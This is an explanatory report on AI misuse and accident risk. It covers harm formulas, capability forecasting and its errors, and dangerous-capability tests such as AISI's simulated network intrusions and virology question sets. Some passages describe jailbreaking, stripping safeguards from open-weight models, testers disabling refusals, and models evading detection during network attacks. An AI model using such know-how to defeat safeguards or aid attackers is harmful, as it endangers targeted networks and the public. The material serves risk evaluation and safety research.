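| Halve the harm per incident (H) | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Halve the chance that safeguards fail (f) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Halve the chance of harmful conduct (c) | 20 | 5 | 25 |

Only a change in the shared term, H, reduces both misuse and accidents, because stronger safeguards affect only misuse and better conduct on ordinary tasks affects only accidents.

Uncertainty about H also affects both estimates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that testers have missed a skill that would raise H to $6 million. If they have, misuse harm is $120 million instead of $20 million, and accident harm is $60 million instead of $10 million. There is therefore a 20% chance that both estimates are six times too low. If the two errors were independent, each with a 20% chance, the chance of both would be only 4%.

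How closely the two estimates move together depends on where the ignorance lies. Let v_H be the variance of the logarithm of H, and let v_M and v_A be the same measure for N × f and K × c. If the three are independent, the correlation between the logarithms of the two harms is

r = v_H / √((v_H + v_M)(v_H + v_A))

The correlation is 0.5 if all three variances are equal, 0.8 if v_H is four times as large as the others, and 0.2 if it is a quarter as large. The two problems are therefore closer to one when a developer knows little about a model's capability, and they become more distinct as the developer tests capability but still knows little about attackers or the model's conduct.

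In practice, changing one of these quantities may change others. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities as a remedy for mistakes. If an upgrade doubled H but cut the chance of harmful conduct to a quarter, accident harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million, while misuse harm would rise from $20 million to $40 million. Training a model to follow instructions more closely could increase misuse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry. If it halved c but raised f from 2% to 3%, total harm would rise from $30 million to $35 million. A rushed release might double both f and c, and so double both harms, without changing the model's capability.

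H is also not exactly the same in both formulas. An attacker picks a harmful task on purpose, whereas an accident can do only as much damage as the system's permissions allow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an agent with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records directly. That restriction limits accidents, but a criminal who wants a written plan for an attack may not need the model to have any permissions.

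Attackers also respond to obstacles. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that jailbreaking a model may take a user more time than the model's help would save. A safeguard that people can eventually defeat may therefore still reduce the number of attempts. This deterrent effect doesn't apply to accidents, because they involve no attacker.

### Harm that depends on context

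*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, for many kinds of misuse, developers cannot improve a model in ways that make safeguards less likely to fail, because whether the model's help is harmful depends on facts it does not have. The formula for misuse is based on the assumption that they can lower the chance of failure this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The danger is in the file, which the model never sees. As they put it, "phishing emails are just regular emails". To be sure of preventing this use, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails, including honest marketing. Similarly, most questions from someone making a biological weapon would be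 about ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

For requests like these, f is close to 1 however well the developer trains refusals. The model gives this help without malfunctioning or being jailbroken. This weakens the argument that links misuse to unreliable behaviour, since a completely reliable model would give the same help. It also means nobody can work out the harm from misuse by examining the model alone. Song and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which is that people can split some harmful tasks into parts that each look harmless.

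Safety engineers have long assessed systems in context, such as a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on frontier models, which considers dangers apart from any specific application.

Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally made the same exception for intimate images shared without consent, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person shown has consented.

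In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) rejects any blanket rule and argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it. Capability is one reason to keep looking at the model, because it limits the harm a model can do in any context, however innocent a request looks. Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for this, since they want red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to give early warning of what new models would let attackers do.

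Limiting a capability is useful only if developers can reduce it without too much harm to legitimate uses. That is hardly possible for writing emails, since marketers and criminals need the same skill, but it is more realistic for specialised knowledge. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, propose absolute limits on a few things, such as detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whatever reason the user gives.

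Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish between suppressing a capability and removing it. Training a model to refuse mostly suppresses the capability, and further training can bring it back. Filtering the training data or making the model unlearn the capability is meant to remove it, although researchers have found that unlearned knowledge can reappear. In the formulas above, suppression lowers f and successful removal lowers H, so only removal also reduces accidents. Siddiqui and colleagues admit that dual-use knowledge is still an unsolved problem, partly because a model may work out harmful information from harmless data.

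The objection from context therefore succeeds against relying on refusals, but not against testing capability. If elicitation is thorough, capability tests can show roughly how much harm is possible. How much harm occurs also depends on who attacks and how well their targets defend themselves. When single requests look innocent, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more from reviewing an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests, and from defences such as email scanners. A scanner can block a dangerous attachment whether a criminal or a malfunctioning agent sent it, so such defences lower H for both misuse and accidents without any change to the model.

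## Forecasts of what the next model will be able to do

Safeguards and laws take time to prepare, and developers can test only models that already exist, so anyone who wants precautions in place before a dangerous capability appears has to forecast it. Forecasters either extrapolate from earlier models or rely on expert judgement, and many of their predictions are now old enough to check. Most of them concern what models can do, so checking them gives more evidence about unforeseen capability than about unforeseen behaviour.

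### Scaling laws

During pre-training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gave the correct tokens in a text of n tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A scaling law relates the loss to the resources used in training. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a common version from 2022:

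L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from models they have already trained, then use the formula to predict the loss of a larger one. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

As an invented example, suppose E is 1.7, the other two terms are 0.2 each, and α and β are both 0.3, so the loss is 2.1. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, making the model and its data each ten times larger halves both terms and lowers the loss to 1.9. This takes a hundred times as much computing power. Another hundredfold increase lowers the loss only to 1.8.

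These predictions are usually accurate. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that actual losses deviate only slightly from the formula across several orders of magnitude. They argue that this made large models a safer investment, because a company could calculate in advance what it would need for a given improvement in loss.

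But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and it does not show which skills the model has. Ganguli and colleagues collected three cases in which a particular skill improved abruptly as models grew:

- GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The rate was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion.
- Versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on a multiple-choice test of language understanding, where guessing gives 25%. The full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.
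- The share of programs written by a Google model that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's abilities to predicting the weather, which is harder for a single day than for a season. A model's performance on one task can change quickly while its average performance barely moves, because each task is such a small part of everything the model does. They warn that harmful skills might appear in the same way.

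### The dispute over sudden gains

Jason Wei and colleagues discussed many sudden jumps in ability as models get larger in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps depended heavily on how researchers scored the answers, since progress that looks sudden under one scoring rule can look smooth under another.

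Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent. The chance of getting all ten right is p¹⁰, so a test that credits only a perfect result will show a jump even if p rises steadily.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right | Chance with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 3% | 39% |
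| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.9% |

The same reasoning may explain part of the jump in addition scores. If an answer counts only when all three digits are correct, and errors are independent, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%, which is a gentler but still steep rise. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the option with the highest probability gets no credit until the right answer becomes the most probable, even if that answer's probability has been growing steadily.

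Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies that forecasters may be able to predict a sudden jump in a score by measuring the underlying skill. But the potential for misuse can still jump. Someone following a long procedure to make a weapon may need every step to be right, so the all-or-nothing score can be the relevant one. A model whose accuracy on each step rises smoothly from 0.70 to 0.99 goes from nearly useless to reliable for this person.

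How sudden the change is also depends on the user. The last column of the table assumes that the user can recognise a failed step and retry it once, which makes even the weakest model fairly useful. An expert who needs help with only one of the ten steps would succeed 70%, 90% or 99% of the time, with no sudden jump. The danger from novices may therefore rise later and more suddenly than the danger from experts.

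Small errors in a forecast of per-step accuracy also grow with the length of the task. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 0.93 per step and it turns out to be 0.97, the predicted chance of completing ten steps is 48%, but the actual chance is 74%. For 50 steps, the chances are 3% and 22%, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about eight.

### Predicting scores on particular tasks

The examples in that dispute came from models now several generations old. Researchers have since tried to predict scores on particular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They usually predict a general measure, such as loss, from the training budget, and then predict the benchmark score from that measure.

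The second stage often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The literature review in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise describes predictions of task performance as much noisier and less reliable than predictions of loss.

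Forecasts are better under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy from the training budget without an intermediate measure. It also gives a formula for how often a model will solve a programming task when allowed several attempts, which matters for misuse because an attacker can often try again.

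*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) drops the assumption that all tasks follow the same kind of curve, since some scores rise steadily, others level off and some get worse as models grow. It trains a small neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the predictions had an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The method also worked for model families and tasks that were not in its training data. However, the network needs earlier scores on a task, so it cannot forecast skills that nobody has started to measure.

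Some forecasting error comes from the benchmarks. A model's score can move up and down near the end of training even when the model is no longer improving much. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured this noise on 30 tasks for OLMo 2 13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and compared it with the error in predicting the model's final score. The correlation was 0.65, so differences in noise account for about 43% of the differences in error. Less noisy benchmarks would therefore make forecasts more accurate even if the models stayed the same.

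### Extrapolating to new agents

Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used for their best models, so outsiders cannot easily apply these methods to them. Pimpale and colleagues looked for a method that needs only public information. Their preferred version predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, from its release date. It then predicts a benchmark score from the rating:

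rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The letters c, d, e and f are constants fitted to past models, and σ is again an S-shaped curve, which can make steady progress look sudden. If the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by 1 each year from a score of 5%, the scores in the next four years will be about 13%, 28%, 51% and 74%.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from the date and 11.9 when predicting them directly from computing power. The most accurate method, with an error of 8.2 points, replaced the rating with a summary of each model's scores on many benchmarks, but those scores were not available for every leading model. Some of these tests looked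 only two months ahead, so they provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

The researchers then made separate forecasts for agents under weak and strong elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with simple scaffolding and 62% with the best public scaffolding. A forecast based on weak elicitation could therefore far underestimate what the next model can do, even if it perfectly predicted that model's score under the same conditions.

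### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict scores on several of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of 421 respondents with the results. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They therefore expected faster AI progress than most people do. The table shows their forecasts beside those of Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026.

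| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Extrapolation by Pimpale and colleagues | Median respondent | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 55%, soon 72% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | no forecast | 60% | 73% |
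| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | no forecast | 40% | 41% |

The extrapolations for programming and cybersecurity assume strong elicitation, while the one for RE-Bench relies on tests with little elicitation. The actual RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks.

Both groups slightly overestimated programming scores and clearly underestimated scores in cybersecurity, the area in the table most closely related to misuse. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend on Cybench and that others expected companies to withhold high scores for fear of scrutiny. Neither reason explains the error in the extrapolation by Pimpale and colleagues. They had noted that few people had yet tried hard to get good results on Cybench, and that their method did not account for new models that reason at length before answering. Both could have made their forecast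 too low.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. The median respondent put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. These three forecasts score about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the results give no evidence that respondents could predict dangerous capabilities as well as they predicted most benchmark scores.

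On weapons, many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's criteria also allowed a higher rating if a model gave meaningfully better help to people with basic training, and respondents underestimated this.

### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) studies this danger in more detail. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments on world events). It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their answer would change if models gained certain capabilities.

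The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions on fixing problems in laboratory experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent expected models to reach this level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached another of the listed capabilities, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

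The respondents were off by more than five years in forecasting a specific, dangerous skill, even though many of them knew the field well and the test already existed. Forecasting a skill that has no test yet is presumably harder.

The institute also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% with three safeguards in place: keeping the weights of frontier models private, protecting the models against jailbreaks, and requiring companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The models' capability is the same in both cases, and screening does not involve the models at all, so the experts evidently thought that society could greatly reduce misuse without making models less capable.

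These percentages are rough estimates of opinion. The experts' median risk estimate was lower for a scenario in which half of non-experts could make a live virus than for one in which a model did well on a troubleshooting test, although the first seems far more dangerous. The direction in which their estimates changed is more informative than the exact numbers.

Forecasters in a later survey made the opposite error and overestimated how much a model would help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The trial measured uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than with their other resources alone. The median respondent expected 12% of novices to complete all three main tasks with the internet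 alone, and 27% with language models as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, but the groups were too small to be sure that one was better than another. The virologists' laboratory skill may have made it harder for them to imagine how much trouble a beginner would have.

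Together, the surveys suggest that models passed a virology test much earlier than experts expected, but helped novices less than experts expected. Predicting faster progress in every forecast would correct only the first error. A forecast of misuse potential has to consider both what the model knows and what a particular person can do with that knowledge.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Models had already matched the virologists by then, which an earlier group of experts had said would raise their estimate to 1.5%. The two groups consisted of different people and the questions were not identical, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that experts change their minds as much as they predict. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results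 of the trial, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

### Who underestimated progress

Recent forecasts of overall AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026) reviewed the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

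Todd's own forecasts were also too low, although they were higher than most. In August 2025, Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and were at 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before then.

The largest forecasting error was about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because answering hard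 questions with known answers seemed so different from having new ideas.

Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025, nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although on an S-shaped curve it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

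Some forecasts were too high or about right. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes very rapid progress towards superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, which they later raised to about 75% with more data. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect so far on overall employment and economic output.

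These comparisons cover only the questions someone thought to ask, and many are about benchmarks that companies compete on. Progress may have been slower on skills that nobody measured. Still, the errors were large enough that a developer should prepare for a dangerous capability without waiting for experts to agree.

### Which dangerous ability will arrive when

Forecasters can predict loss accurately and can often predict broad trends and average scores, but individual skills are harder to predict. In 2024 research cited by Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen found that models' overall performance on a large collection of tasks was predictable but their performance on individual tasks was not. A company can therefore be fairly confident that its next model will be better without knowing whether it will be much better at chemistry or at finding security flaws.

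Forecasts of when models will reach a given score are especially uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert score on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents matched it before the end of 2025, within the interval, but a range of almost eight years is of little help to a company deciding when to have a safeguard ready. For a score of 90% on Cybench, their interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029, even with strong elicitation.

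None of these methods can predict when a capability will appear if it is missing from the forecaster's list, and some capabilities are discovered only after release. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of the video game *AI Dungeon*, whose makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that they could get it to discuss any subject, which the developers had not planned for. Even a perfect forecast of the model's role-playing score would not have revealed this.

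## Tests of what a model could do for an attacker

Once a model exists, testers can measure whether it can break into a computer network instead of forecasting it. They build a simulated network, tell the model to break in and see how far it gets. In April 2026, a model completed such an attack for the first time, on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models had broken into a much better protected one in every run they finished. Because a model may be able to do more than it did in a test, these results set only a lower bound on its ability. They also don't measure how likely anyone is to cause harm with it.

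### Choosing the attacker and the tasks

A test starts from a threat scenario. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, advises testers to name the harmful outcome, the attacker, the resources the attacker already has and the obstacle that the model might remove. How much a model's skill matters depends on the attacker. A clear explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges, but it might help a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

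*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers routinely describe attackers vaguely, and proposes describing them by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, a concern that a test designed around a lone amateur would not have addressed.

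The tasks stand in for parts of the attack. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common kind of cybersecurity test, the model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Each challenge covers only a few skills, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also builds cyber ranges. These are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out many steps in sequence and recover from its mistakes.

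The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) gave models an easy test, with a flaw planted in a small piece of code, and a hard one, with a previously unknown flaw in a much larger piece. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, every model scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, while all nine frontier models scored zero on the real one. Booz Allen wrote that Anthropic's models had spotted the real flaw, so The Next Web suggests that the zeros reflect how the test was scored and not what happened in every attempt.

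### Bringing out the full capability

Elicitation can change a score just as much. Better scaffolding nearly doubled one model's score on programming problems, as Pimpale and colleagues found, and testers can also let a model work for longer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two of AISI's ranges. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power that a model used during the attempt, and it showed no sign of levelling off. If S is the number of steps completed and C is the number of tokens allowed, then

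S = a + b × log₁₀ C

where a and b are constants for each model. As an invented example, a model that completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 steps with 100 million would complete 22 with a billion. A tester who stops at 100 million tokens will therefore underestimate what a patient attacker could get from the model. Patience can also be cheap. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

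A low score may therefore reflect weak elicitation or chance. After 12 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding within three attempts.

Scores can also be too high if testers do not reset a target properly between models, because the second model's score will then partly reflect the first model's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used the progress a different model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money.

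Testers often also switch off a model's safeguards, because a model that refuses a task would otherwise score zero, just like one that can't do it. With safeguards off, the score shows what the model could do for someone who had jailbroken it, stolen its weights or received special access. The public version may be much less helpful to an attacker. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is the more capable model, so a higher score with safeguards off can coincide with less help for an ordinary user who wants to attack something.

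### Comparing the model with other resources

Testers need something to compare a score with. One option is how well human experts do on the same tasks. Another is what the attacker could achieve without the model. The difference is called marginal risk, which for a single attacker can be written as

marginal risk = P(success with the model) − P(success with other resources)

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes this approach in its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, as CSIS points out. In the January 2025 draft, NIST asks developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how they will manage the risk, protect the weights from theft and measure the risk. It also asks them to have adequate safeguards in place before release, watch for misuse afterwards and publish information about how they manage it. Capability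 tests are part of measuring the risk, while most of the other steps concern safeguards and access.

Marginal risk depends on what else is available to the attacker, and Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to agree on a baseline. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success alone and a 30% chance with a new model, so the marginal risk is 25 percentage points. If a freely available model already raises the chance to 28%, the new model adds only two points, although it is just as capable. The attacker's total chance of success could therefore keep rising over a series of releases that each add two points, without any single release looking alarming. Developers can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

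Developers then need a threshold, a level of capability that triggers a response. The World Internet Conference group recommends setting thresholds in advance and testing before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The wording matters because a threshold turns a gradual scale into a yes-or-no decision. For example, a model can reach "Critical", the top cyber level in OpenAI's framework, by devising and carrying out a novel attack on "hardened targets" from only a high-level goal, so the rating depends partly on what counts as hardened.

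### AISI's simulated company networks

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

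Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both ranges. The table gives the newer version's results on both ranges and on AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, as quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

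| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
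| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The improvement from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The gap could also reflect a smaller change in accuracy per step. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, success rates of 30% and 60% would correspond to accuracies of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step.

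The results for Zero Energy are much clearer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, which puts its success rate under these conditions above about 78% at 95% confidence. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

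GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, the harder of the two ranges, although The Decoder reports that it nearly completed The Last Ones. Zero Energy separated the best models completely, whereas The Last Ones had almost stopped distinguishing between them. Sol's failure does not prove that it lacks the ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompts might have been enough.

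### How far the results apply to real networks

AISI's Zero Energy range had automated security controls, but no security team was watching the network and responding. The test therefore does not show whether the models could have avoided detection by people or kept their access once somebody noticed them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that this gap matters. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%.

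According to Thesis9, a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but in effect they began like an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network. This may be a realistic starting point for a criminal who has tricked an employee into running malicious software. The results are therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

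Other conditions could have made the task harder or easier. The models had no internet access, which an attacker would normally have. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems, so there were fewer ways in but also less to explore. AISI describes the results as a lower bound on the models' abilities, which it thinks probably go further.

Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened" targets, whereas AISI counts Zero Energy as support for OpenAI's view that the model can attack hardened targets. The two evaluators probably used targets of different difficulty, so both results can be correct. Together they suggest that the model is dangerous to many networks but not yet to the best defended ones.

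A high score does not by itself mean that harm is likely, because someone must also want to attack, get past the safeguards and choose a target that cannot withstand the attack. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is a fair reason not to treat a score as a forecast of damage, but it is less reassuring about open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. The best of these trail the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. If that gap holds, testing a closed model with its safeguards off gives defenders some warning of what anyone will later be able to download. AISI cautions, however, that the past pace of open-weight models does not show whether they will match the most recent jumps.

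### Whether anyone expected the skill

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to have these cyber skills and that they had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The model's system card is consistent with this, reporting a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder reports that AISI also concluded, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that such skills were a by-product of broader progress. If that is right, developers cannot stop a model from getting better at hacking just by leaving out explicit cyber training.

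A capability that arises as a by-product can still be foreseen. AISI had tracked cyber skills since 2023 and knew that they were improving quickly, so it could expect better models to be better attackers. The speed of improvement was harder to foresee. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Constantin that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". According to Thesis9, AISI had already raised its forecasts several times in 2026.

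Both Astra models got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had also not seen in its ranges before. It could see this partly because it had not planted a route. When testers plant a flaw, they learn whether a model can find something they already know about. An open-ended network can measure known capabilities too, and can also reveal some that nobody thought to test.

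### Expert-level questions in virology

Testers cannot let a model practise an attack with a dangerous virus, so biology tests rely much more on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions that focus on practical knowledge, including the kind people usually learn by doing the work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

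The comparison is demanding because the experts were working in fields they knew well. But "expert level" depends on which questions are asked and which experts take part. In August 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on other questions about practical knowledge and troubleshooting before publishing the model's weights. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the leading models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. On those questions, the leading models roughly matched experts instead of scoring twice as high.

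By 2025, AISI was also reporting that frontier models had passed expert baselines on a range of biology and chemistry tests, according to CSIS. The Virology Capabilities Test now matters mainly as a past warning sign. Once models outscore most specialists, further gains are a poor measure of how much more dangerous they have become, because knowledge may no longer be the main obstacle. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and trials with novices have found far less benefit than the test scores might suggest.

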